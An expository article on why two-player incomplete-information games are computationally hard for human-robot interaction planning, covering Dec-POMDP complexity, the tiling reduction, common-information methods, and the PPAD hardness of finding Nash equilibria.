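# Why the two-player incomplete-information game is intractable for human-robot interaction, and what approximations give up

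## Human-robot interaction written as a game

Human-robot interaction studies robots that work around people, such as self-driving cars on public roads, arms on assembly lines, and helpers in homes and hospitals. The robot and a person nearby each choose their actions, and how well each does depends on both choices. Game theory treats this as a two-player game. If at least one player does not know what the other wants, it is an incomplete-information game.

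Roboticists adopted this description around 2016. Two of the best known, Dorsa Sadigh and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, worked mainly on self-driving cars. They thought the game was the natural way to describe how a robot and a person interact, but that solving it was hopeless. Their robots therefore ran on simpler models, each of which leaves out part of the game.

### A car that needs to merge

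Suppose a self-driving car has to move one lane to the left. A human driver in that lane is travelling at the same speed, slightly behind, and the gap ahead of her is a little too short. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes how cars of the time predicted what such a driver would do. Some assumed that she would hold her speed. Others assumed that she would follow one of a few known trajectories, or treated her as a disturbance of limited size. None of these forecasts changes with the robot's own plan, so the planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle to avoid. The car drops back and waits because the forecast shows that the gap will still be too short in five seconds.

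Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, called the resulting behaviour "defensive and opaque". If the car starts to edge across, many drivers will ease off the accelerator and open a gap that the forecast did not include. A planner can find this manoeuvre only if its prediction of the driver takes the robot's plan as an input. With such a prediction, their car merged in front of people to make them slow down and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first, though nobody had programmed it to do either. Some years later Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, still found the moving-obstacle assumption common in the industry.

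Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), a Berkeley group that included Dragan, observed that designers usually give a car a selfish objective, made up of its own safety and driving quality. This had done little harm while cars only predicted people and kept clear of them, but cars that plan with game-theoretic methods had begun to cut people off.

The driver also predicts what the car will do, so a model that only predicts her reaction is not yet a game. If she expects the car to give way, she may speed up and close the gap. Whether she expects that depends on what she thinks the car is trying to do, and the car's best plan depends on what she expects. A model of both sides at once is more complex, and is easiest to build up from the one-player case.

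### From one decision-maker to two

The standard model of a single decision-maker acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over a horizon, the number of time steps it plans for. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it has observed so far. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state, and knowing the past as well would not help it choose better actions, so a policy can be a table with one action for each state and time step.

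A car cannot observe whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models cases like this by giving the agent observations that depend on the state but do not necessarily reveal it. The agent's policy must assign actions to whole histories of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible observations per step, there are more than a million histories after ten steps. The agent can summarise a history as a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, and update the belief as new observations arrive.

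In the third chapter of her thesis Sadigh adds the second player. The state is

s = (x, θ_R, θ_H)

where x is the physical state, which on a road means the position, heading and speed of each car. The reward parameters θ_R and θ_H are the numbers that fix what the robot and the human want. Both players see x. The robot does not see θ_H and the human does not see θ_R. At each step t the robot applies a control u_R^t and the human applies u_H^t, for instance some steering and some acceleration, and the physical state moves on according to

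x^(t+1) = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).

The function f is deterministic, which Sadigh considers reasonable for short interactions. This assumption also supports her argument that the interaction between the two agents remains a complex problem even with perfect sensors and predictable physics.

Each player has its own reward at every step, r_R or r_H, and each reward depends on the actions of both. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, wrote the totals over a horizon T as

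R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H; θ_R) = Σ_t r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; θ_R)

R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H; θ_H) = Σ_t r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; θ_H)

where x^0 is the starting state and u_R and u_H without a time index stand for whole sequences of controls. In the driving work the human's parameters are weights on a handful of features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. A driver with a large weight on speed and a small one on closeness is an aggressive driver. The two reward functions may share terms (neither side wants a crash), but they will rarely be identical. Sadigh gives the example of rehabilitation, where a patient and a robot may want the same outcome in the long run and still disagree about the next few minutes.

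Putting the unknown parameters inside the state follows an idea from John Harsanyi. According to *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025), he showed in 1967 how to turn a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information by adding a chance move. This move assigns each player a set of parameters that only that player sees. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler later extended the approach to repeated games, and Sadigh cites their work for the term. Harsanyi's construction also requires a probability distribution over the parameters. Sadigh's statement of the game does not specify one, although players need some starting point to form beliefs.

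The robot has a belief about θ_H, and the driver has one about θ_R. The driver's behaviour depends on her belief, so the robot also needs a belief about that belief, and so on. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (August 2026) covers games in which both players know all the parameters and only their measurements differ. According to the paper, if a parameter were unknown, each player would have to track a separate hierarchy of beliefs for every value it might take. Problems with unknown parameters have no general closed-form solution, even with one player, linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

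### What would count as a solution

In a one-player problem, the solution is the policy with the highest expected reward, but with two players, each player's best policy depends on the other's. A best response is a player's best policy when the other player's policy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone.

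The merge can be simplified to one simultaneous choice between going and yielding. In this example, if both cars go, they collide and each side gets a payoff of −10. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 2 and the one that yields gets 1. If both yield, they get 0. Each side does best by going if the other yields and yielding if the other goes, so there is one equilibrium in which the robot goes and the human yields, and another in which they swap roles. In a third equilibrium, each side goes at random with probability 2/13, and both do worse on average than in either of the others. In the full game, the players choose whole policies over many steps with hidden parameters on both sides, but the definition of an equilibrium is the same.

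Sadigh and Dragan did not suppose that people pick the best action every time. Their model of a person is noisily rational: the probability of an action sequence rises exponentially with its reward,

P(u_H | x^0, u_R, θ_H) ∝ exp(R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H; θ_H)).

A plan worth one unit of reward more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a plan worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. The same formula lets a robot learn about the person. If b(θ_H) is its belief before it watches her act, Dragan gives the belief afterwards as

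b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) · P(u_H | x^0, u_R, θ_H).

Suppose an attentive driver would brake for a nudging car 90 percent of the time and a distracted one 20 percent of the time. If a robot initially considers the two equally likely, nudges, and sees the driver brake, it should put the probability that she is attentive at about 82 percent. However, the formula models the driver as responding to a given robot plan u_R, whereas a person playing the game would also consider how the robot will react to her.

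### Complexity classes in practice

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. These classifications describe the worst case, so particular instances may be much easier. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) classifies planning models in this way. It also introduces the Dec-POMDP, a POMDP controlled by several agents with one shared reward and separate private observations. If each agent can also have its own reward, the model is a partially observable stochastic game, as is the game between a robot and a driver.

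The figures in the table show typical growth rates for a problem of size 20. They are not running times of any particular program.

| Class | What it means in practice | Problem complete for it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Time grows as a power of the size; with a cube, 8,000 steps | Finite-horizon MDP |
| PSPACE | Memory stays modest, but known exact methods take exponential time; about a million steps | Finite-horizon POMDP |
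| NEXP | Exact methods most likely take doubly exponential time; a number of steps with 315,653 digits | Finite-horizon Dec-POMDP with two or more agents |
| PPAD | A solution certainly exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find it | Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. It is a theorem that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly every specialist believes the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but this is unproven. A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would establish it, because NP lies inside PSPACE. No one has found that proof yet, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related result, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described this as an algebraic analogue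 that the field had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

PPAD covers problems of finding a solution that is guaranteed to exist, while the other three rows concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether some policy earns at least a given total. A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, so the problem is to find one. The hardness of PPAD problems also rests on a conjecture.

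### The objections as their authors made them

Sadigh names two fundamental limits of the game. The first is its computational complexity, which she calls "prohibitive even in discrete state and action spaces", citing Bernstein's theorem and a 2004 paper by Eric Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein on partially observable stochastic games. She adds that no methods are known for continuous spaces. The second is that the game describes people badly, since they "do not solve games in everyday tasks" unless they are playing chess. Here she cites a 2002 study of strategic reasoning by Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang. She also remarks that solutions are Nash equilibria and it is unclear which one to select.

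Dragan, writing in the same year, raises three problems with the game, and the choice of equilibrium is now one of them. First, the game is computationally intractable. Second, if the two reward functions differ, it will have many equilibria, so even a robot that had computed all of them would not know which one the person was using. Third, even if both problems were solved, the game would still be a poor model of everyday decisions.

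Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, who worked on assembly, assistive arms and table-carrying, give a third list in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017). They start from a robot that maximises its expected reward over the policies the human might follow, and they find four obstacles to computing its policy.

| Objection | Sadigh | Dragan | Nikolaidis and colleagues |
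|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Prohibitive even in discrete spaces | Intractable | Exhaustive search for equilibria intractable in most cases |
| Continuous spaces | No known methods | Not in the list | Not in the list |
| Human behaviour | People do not solve everyday games | Poor model of everyday decisions | Bounded rationality makes actions hard to predict |
| Several equilibria | Unclear which to select | Many if the rewards differ | Usual even if the rewards are equal |
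| Unknown human reward | Part of the game's definition | Part of the game's definition | An obstacle in its own right |

The lists overlap considerably, but their claims about computation concern different problems. Sadigh's sources are about planning when each agent has private observations. For PPAD, Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a survey by Christos Papadimitriou on the complexity of finding Nash equilibria, which is difficult even when no information is hidden. Dragan cites no source for the claim about computation.

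Only Sadigh's list includes continuous spaces as a separate objection. Dragan mentions them later in her paper, when she explains why her robots do not solve a POMDP over the driver's hidden parameters. She writes that even POMDPs with simpler dynamics are intractable when states and actions are continuous. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) describe earlier work by Nikolaidis as an exception that proposed to solve the full POMDP, though for discrete states and actions.

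Dragan ties the problem of multiple equilibria to conflicting interests, while Nikolaidis and colleagues think that most real problems have several equilibria even when the partners want the same thing. They argue that without some way of signalling, it is impossible to know which equilibrium the agents will choose. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) later found multiple Pareto-optimal equilibria in a pick-and-place task where a robot and a simulated human worked side by side on separate goals. In a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, neither side can do better without making the other worse off. They suggested that people settle on one equilibrium through social norms and personality.

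The solution to the game also serves different purposes in these works. In Sadigh's thesis, it is a pair of policies, one of which the robot would carry out. Dragan introduces solving the game as one way to model what the person will do, and Nikolaidis and colleagues also treat the human's policy as something the robot has to estimate. If an equilibrium is mainly a forecast of human behaviour, then evidence about how people reason directly affects whether it would be worth computing, even on a fast enough machine.

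## Why private information makes joint planning so hard

Sadigh's claim that the game is prohibitive even in discrete spaces rests mainly on a theorem about teams, modeled as Dec-POMDPs. The agents in a Dec-POMDP can agree on a joint policy, one policy for each agent, before they start, but they cannot pool their observations afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps, assuming fewer steps than states. The same problem is in PSPACE for a POMDP and in P for an MDP.

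NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in exponential time when given a correct solution, which may itself be exponentially long. Dec-POMDPs belong to this class because a joint policy is a list of actions, one for every observation history of every agent. Given such a list, a computer can calculate the expected reward in exponential time by going through every possible sequence of observations. It is harder to show that Dec-POMDPs are as difficult as any other problem in the class.

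### The tiling proof

Bernstein and colleagues did this with a reduction, a recipe that turns any instance of a problem already known to be NEXP-complete into a Dec-POMDP of similar size, so that solving the Dec-POMDP also solves the original problem. They used the tiling problem, which gives a set of square tile types, rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and a number n. The question is whether tiles can fill an n × n grid so that all neighbours fit and a particular type lies in the top left corner. Tiling is so hard because n is written in binary. Eleven binary digits are enough to write 1,024, but a grid of that width has more than a million cells.

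For n = 1,024, the Dec-POMDP works as follows:

1. The environment picks two cells of the grid at random, one bit at a time. Each cell has two coordinates of ten bits each, so this takes 40 steps, during which the agents can do nothing but watch.
2. Agent one sees the bits of the first cell and agent two sees the bits of the second. Neither sees the other's.
3. Meanwhile, the state keeps track of how the cells are related: whether they are the same, whether the second is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, and whether the first is the top left corner. It does not store the cells themselves, because that would take a separate state for each of about a trillion pairs. A few small automata that read the bits as they arrive can keep track of the relations.
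4. Each agent names a tile for its own cell. If the cells are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the cells are neighbours, the tiles must fit, and a tile for the corner must be of the required type. The agents get a reward of 0 if they pass all these checks and −1 if they fail any.

Each agent's policy must assign a tile to every cell the agent might see, so it defines a complete tiling of the grid. If a valid tiling exists, both agents can follow it and never incur a penalty. Conversely, suppose their expected reward is 0. Every pair of cells has some chance of coming up, so no pair can lead to a penalty. The check on identical cells then guarantees that both agents use the same tiling, and the other checks guarantee that this tiling is valid. Some joint policy therefore has an expected reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists.

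The proof depends on keeping each agent ignorant of the other's cell. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that agents who knew both cells could pretend to have a tiling. For example, if they knew the cells were the same, they could both give a tile they had agreed on beforehand.

This result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs without any unproved assumption. Through the reduction, such an algorithm would provide one for every problem in NEXP. But NEXP includes every problem solvable in exponential time, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that some of these have no polynomial-time algorithm. The estimate that Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time is less certain, because nobody has proved that NEXP contains problems without exponential-time algorithms.

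Even approximating the best joint policy remains NEXP-hard in the worst case, according to a result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011; journal version 2004).

### How quickly policies multiply

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each agent has two actions and gets one of two observations after each step. Its policy is then a tree with one decision at the root, two at the second step, four at the third, and so on, which makes 2^T − 1 decisions over T steps. Each decision has two options, so each agent has 2^(2^T − 1) possible policies.

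| Steps | Decisions in one tree | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 2^30, about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, about 2.1 billion | 2^62, about 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 | 2^2046, about 8 × 10^615 |

A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need about 146 years for the five-step problem.

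A single agent in a POMDP has just as many policy trees to choose from, but it does not have to compare whole trees, because its best continuation depends only on its current belief. It can plan what to do after one observation without considering what it would have done after another. In a team, these decisions are linked because agent two cannot tell which observation agent one received, so it has to pick an action that works reasonably well with agent one's plans for all of them.

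### Why one belief is not enough

In one example, two radio transmitters share a channel, and a message gets through only if exactly one of them sends. After each step, each transmitter gets a noisy signal about whether there was a collision, so one may detect a collision when the other does not. To decide whether to send next, the first transmitter has to predict whether the second will send, which depends on what the second detected and on the second's plan. A belief about the state of the channel does not include this information, and the two transmitters' beliefs may differ anyway.

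Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, the second paper that Sadigh cites, found a way to plan despite this. They defined an agent's belief as a probability distribution over the state and the policy trees that the other agents might follow from then on. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each round, it builds every tree that consists of a first action and, for each observation, a tree from the previous round. With two actions and two observations, k old trees give 2k² new ones. The algorithm then discards a tree if, for every possible belief, some other tree is at least as good. Linear programming can test for this.

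Discarding one agent's tree leaves the other agents with fewer possibilities to consider, which may make some of their trees unnecessary too, so the algorithm keeps cycling through the agents until it can discard no more. This also saves work in later rounds, because the algorithm never builds the larger trees that would have contained a discarded one.

In a symposium version of the paper, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues reported a test on two transmitters, with five states, two actions and two observations. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, a brute-force version that kept every tree ran out of memory after three steps. The new algorithm, which pruned trees, completed four. By then it was keeping about 330 trees per agent, or about 1 percent of the 32,768 that brute force would have kept. The next round would have begun by building more than 200,000 trees for each agent. Storing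 the value of each one for every state and every tree of the other agent would have taken over 200 billion numbers.

If the agents share a reward, the algorithm always keeps at least one optimal joint policy. If their rewards differ, it leaves each agent with a set of policies and does not choose among them, so even without its memory problems it would not have given a robot an equilibrium to follow. It may also discard policies that are only tied with others, which can be undesirable in a game.

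### What competition adds

A robot and a driver have different rewards, which might make their problem harder than a team's. Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition adds complexity*, studied games between two teams of equal size. They asked whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. If each team has at least two members, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, which is NEXP with access to an oracle that answers any problem in NP in one step. This class contains NEXP and is probably larger.

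Their proof uses a harder version of tiling, which asks whether there is a valid tiling whose bottom row is not the top row of any valid tiling. The first team has to know a tiling, and the second team tries to continue it from its bottom row. Each team again needs two members, because a single player would learn both cells that the game is checking and could make up tiles that fit.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk say they do not know how hard the problem is with one player on each side, as with a robot and a driver, or with one player against many. Allen later proved NEXP^NP-completeness for teams of any size, but had to change the question. In the changed version, the first team needs a positive reward only when the second team also gets one, so it can ignore opponents who would harm themselves just to hurt it. It is reasonable to assume that most drivers would not do this. Still, neither question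 is about finding an equilibrium, and both proofs use private observations in the same way as the original theorem.

### Easier kinds of teamwork

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for kinds of Dec-POMDP that are easier to solve than the general case. In one of their examples, two rovers on a grid want to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other. Its movements do not affect how the other moves (independent transitions) or what the other observes (independent observations), and the two positions together make up the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that under these conditions a rover does not need to remember its past, because its best policy depends only on its current position and the time.

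This removes the doubly exponential growth. An agent with two local states and two actions has 20 decisions to make over ten steps, so it has about a million policies instead of 2^1023. For some problems of this kind in which a team tries to reach a goal, Goldman and Zilberstein give algorithms that find the best joint policy in polynomial time. Adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered.

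Restricting the policies also makes the problem easier. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed that if each agent must always respond to the same observation in the same way, the team's problem is NP-complete. The agents may do worse because they cannot use anything they learned earlier.

The rovers' conditions do not hold on a road. A driver watches the car next to her, so what she observes depends on what it does. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that agents with independent transitions but dependent observations need their entire history to act optimally. This makes sense for a driver and a robot, since each can learn what the other wants only from how it has behaved so far. But another feature of their game makes it easier than a general Dec-POMDP.

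### The theorem applied to a robot and a driver

In the tiling proof, the agents' private information keeps growing until each has received 20 private bits and could have any of about a million histories. In Sadigh's game, both players see the physical state x at every step, and the only private information is θ_R and θ_H, which never change. Each player can usually work out the other's actions too. In Sadigh's driving simulator, for example, steering changes a moving car's heading and the accelerator changes its speed, and both players can see heading and speed. However long the interaction lasts, the driver's reward parameters are the only thing she knows that the robot does not.

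Making θ_R the first cell and θ_H the second would not save the proof. The state includes the parameters, so the model would need a separate state for each pair of cells. The original construction reveals the cells bit by bit to avoid this. Allen also notes that putting the cells into the state would make the Dec-POMDP exponentially larger than the tiling problem it came from, and the reduction would no longer prove anything.

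The theorem cannot hold for a team version of Sadigh's game. Suppose the two players share a reward, and the physical states, actions and parameter values are finite and listed in tables. The dynamics are deterministic, so once the players have fixed their policies, each pair (θ_R, θ_H) leads to exactly one sequence of physical states. With ten possible values for each parameter and 20 steps, there are at most 100 sequences, and the players can face at most 2,000 situations. The part of the joint policy that covers these situations is therefore short enough to write down and check in polynomial time. This puts the problem in NP, which is provably smaller than NEXP.

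### Planning over public beliefs

A general method also exists for using what both players can see. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator who knows everything the agents all know but none of their private information. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately know, because the right action may depend on that private information. Each agent then applies the rule to what it privately knows and takes the resulting action.

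They illustrate this with a one-step problem. Two agents both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit. Each agent has four possible combinations of bits and two actions, so it has 16 policies, and the two agents together have 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator sees the common bit and can deal with its two values separately. For each value, each agent has four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator has to check only 32 pairs in all.

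With more steps, the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden part is the state plus the agents' private information, its actions are prescriptions, and its belief is the one an outsider would hold given only the public information. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis prove that the coordinator can do exactly as well as the original team. Nobody has to play the coordinator, because each agent can compute the prescriptions from what they all know.

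The method makes small versions of the merge easy to solve. Suppose the driver and the robot shared a reward. The driver is either hurried or relaxed, the robot is either close to its exit or not, and both choose whether to go or yield at each of five steps. Each player's policy would contain 31 decisions for each of its two types, which makes 2^124 pairs of policies. The coordinator instead chooses between four prescriptions for each player at each step, or 16 pairs. The driver's next action reveals her type if the coordinator tells her to go when hurried and yield when relaxed, but reveals nothing if it tells her to do the same in both cases. Each player's type is either fully known or as uncertain as at the start, so there are three possible beliefs about each player and nine in total. Planning five steps takes 9 × 16 × 5 = 720 evaluations for each physical state.

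If the physical dynamics were partly random, the number of possible sequences could grow exponentially, and the argument that put the problem in NP would fail. But a computer could still work through the public histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and the weights of the parameter values, so the team problem would stay in PSPACE, like a POMDP.

The coordinator reduction assumes that the agents have agreed on a plan. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies this reduction as exact, meaning it preserves both values and solutions, but warns that treating a team as one planner hides how separate agents would choose between several equally good joint actions. A robot's designer can fix the robot's part of a plan in advance, but cannot agree on the other part with every driver the robot will meet.

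Even with an agreed plan, the number of prescriptions can be enormous. A driver with five possible accelerations and 20 possible values of θ_H has 5^20 prescriptions, about 95 trillion, at every step. Finding the best pair of prescriptions is NP-hard in general, even with only one step to plan, because tiling can be written as a problem of this kind. Each player's private parameter is a cell of the grid, and both players name a tile after a single step. With all pairs of cells listed in tables, the size of this model is polynomial in n, and Allen notes that tiling is NP-complete when n is written in unary, as a row of n marks.

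Tables also make the problem look easier, because complexity is measured relative to the length of the description. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, who also use tables, note that more compact descriptions may make the complexity higher. A roboticist would normally describe a reward with a formula. In the tiling example, a short formula could take two 20-bit parameters and check whether the tiles fit, without listing the trillion pairs. The one-step problem would then be NEXP-hard, as in the original theorem, because of the number of things a player might privately want, however short the interaction.

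These examples need a reward that compares both players' private parameters. In Sadigh's game, each reward depends on only one player's parameters, and the rewards in the driving experiments were weighted sums of a few features. The hardness proofs show only that no method will be fast for every reward a designer might write, so they don't rule out a fast method for rewards this simple.

### When the players have separate rewards

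The theorem is about finding the best joint policy, while solving Sadigh's game means finding an equilibrium. An equilibrium can differ from the best joint policy even when the agents are a team. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis describe a common approach in which agents take turns switching to their best response until none can improve alone. This produces an equilibrium, but it may be much worse than the best joint policy. So even when the best joint policy is provably hard to find, some equilibrium might be easier to find. Computing equilibria has its own complexity theory, centered on the class PPAD.

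With separate rewards, the coordinator also loses its main advantage. It chose both prescriptions, so it always knew what to infer from an action. In a game, the robot has to guess which rule the driver is following. Suppose she is equally likely to be hurried or relaxed, hurried drivers always accelerate, and the robot sees her accelerate. If relaxed drivers never accelerate, she is certainly hurried. If they bluff by accelerating a fifth of the time, the probability that she is hurried is about 83 percent, and if they always bluff, it is 50 percent. The robot's belief therefore depends on the driver's strategy, which depends on how the robot will react, which depends on its belief.

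This interferes with backward induction, the standard technique of solving the last step first and working backwards. To solve the last step, the players need to know what they will believe when they get there, which depends on strategies for earlier steps that they have not yet chosen. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, concluded that the technique does not work for such games in general, but does work if the same public observations always lead to the same beliefs, whatever strategies the players have used. In that case, backward induction finds an equilibrium by solving a series of one-step games.

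The exception covers some realistic situations. In one, all private information becomes public after a single step. In another, each player has a private state whose next value depends only on public information and chance. The condition can fail when the delay is longer than one step. Sadigh's game is outside the exception because the robot's beliefs have to depend on the strategy it assumes the driver is using. Her reward parameters stay the same and never become public, and her behaviour is the only evidence about them.

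*Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) extended this approach to games with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Under its assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium of the kind the method finds, though it may have other Nash equilibria. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) extended the approach to perfect Bayesian equilibria, which specify the players' beliefs as well as their strategies.

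Separate rewards also invalidate the argument that put the team version in NP. A team needs to plan only for situations that will arise if everyone follows the plan. An equilibrium must also specify what the robot would do if the driver departed from her policy, because that response may be what deters her. With two actions per player, there are 4^T possible sequences of joint actions over T steps, about a million for ten steps and a trillion for twenty. An equilibrium may therefore have no short description, even when play would follow only a few paths.

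So neither of the papers that Sadigh cites for the claim proves that her game is prohibitive in discrete spaces. One proves a theorem about a different problem, and the other presents an algorithm that reached four steps in its first test. Her game does have serious difficulties of its own, because the number of prescriptions is large and beliefs depend on strategies, but a small discrete version with a few possible parameter values and a short horizon might well be solvable.

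The theorem would be more relevant to a game in which the players see different things. A parked van may hide a pedestrian from the robot but not from the driver, while the robot's radar detects a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot. Each then has private observations of a changing situation, as in a Dec-POMDP. Sadigh's game leaves such cases out. Including them would make the model more realistic, but would also bring it closer to the problem that Bernstein and colleagues proved to be so hard.

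## Finding and choosing an equilibrium when interests differ

Even if a robot and a driver knew each other's rewards exactly, they would still have to compute an equilibrium and work out which equilibrium the other is playing. A faster computer does not help with the second problem.

Both problems arise when a robot car and a human driver reach a junction at the same time. Each can go or yield, and if both yield, they block the junction and lose time. The robot's payoff comes first in each cell.

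| | Human goes | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Robot yields | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

Like the merge in the earlier example, this game has two pure equilibria, in which one side goes and the other yields, and one mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the driver goes with probability p, the robot's expected payoff is 2 − 12p if it goes and p − 1 if it yields. These are equal when p = 3/13, or about 23 percent. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium both sides go with this probability. Each side's expected payoff is then −10/13, or about −0.77. They collide in about 5 percent of encounters, and both wait in about 59 percent.

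### Why no fast method is known

With n actions per player, a computer can find every pure equilibrium by checking the n² cells of the table. But some games have none. In every cell of rock-paper-scissors, at least one player would rather switch. In such games, the computer has to find which actions each player mixes. Linear programming gives the probabilities for the right combination of actions, but with 20 actions per player there are about a trillion combinations to try.

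A standard proof that an equilibrium always exists uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place. The proof constructs a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards better actions, so any point it leaves in place is an equilibrium. Farina (2024), in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, notes that computing an equilibrium is therefore no harder than computing a Brouwer fixed point, and that every known existence proof relies on Brouwer's theorem.

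A problem about lines illustrates PPAD. Suppose there are 2^100 points, joined by arrows so that each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the line from the given point can't revisit any point and so has to end. Following the arrows will eventually reach that end, but this could take about 10^30 steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

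Papadimitriou defined the class largely to capture the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria, and conjectured that the problem was complete for it. Confirming this took more than a decade, first for games with four players, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). In *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part II)* (2024), Farina outlines a hardness proof that turns the line problem into a Brouwer map, then turns the map into a game whose equilibrium probabilities reveal a fixed point. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore also find the end of any such line.

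An equilibrium is easy to find in two extreme cases. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If the players have identical rewards, the cell of the payoff table with the highest payoff is an equilibrium. A robot and a driver fall between these extremes, where finding an equilibrium can be hard. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1.

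The Lemke–Howson algorithm, published in 1964, nevertheless "performs very well in practice", according to *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014). Chen and colleagues showed that its bad cases do not depend on rare coincidences in the payoffs. Even after small random changes to the payoffs, neither this algorithm nor any other takes polynomial time on average, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm. But this result is about how running time grows with the size of the table, so it is little guide to the time needed for a small one. A robot that considers five accelerations and three steering angles for each car has only a 15 × 15 table to solve.

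### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A robot might not need an exact equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the smallest ε that a polynomial-time algorithm is known to guarantee for two players from one third to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee.

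This is still a large error for a car. Payoffs at the junction span 12 units, so a player could miss out on about 3.7 units at an error of 0.3095. If both cars yield, either could gain 3 units by going instead, so the deadlock counts as an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.25, which is within the guarantee.

For any smaller fixed error, known algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). Ignoring constants, that is about 10^30 steps for 1,000 actions. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that no algorithm can be much faster for some small constant error, assuming that PPAD problems take close to exponential time. This assumption is modelled on the exponential time hypothesis for the logic problem 3-SAT. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported 3-SAT algorithms fast enough to refute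 that hypothesis. However, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reported algorithms save too little time to contradict the PPAD version.

Deng and colleagues also showed that allowing a larger error does not help in general when there are more players. Under the same assumption, for every fixed error below 1, there is some fixed number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. This matters more for a robot in a crowd than for one facing a single driver.

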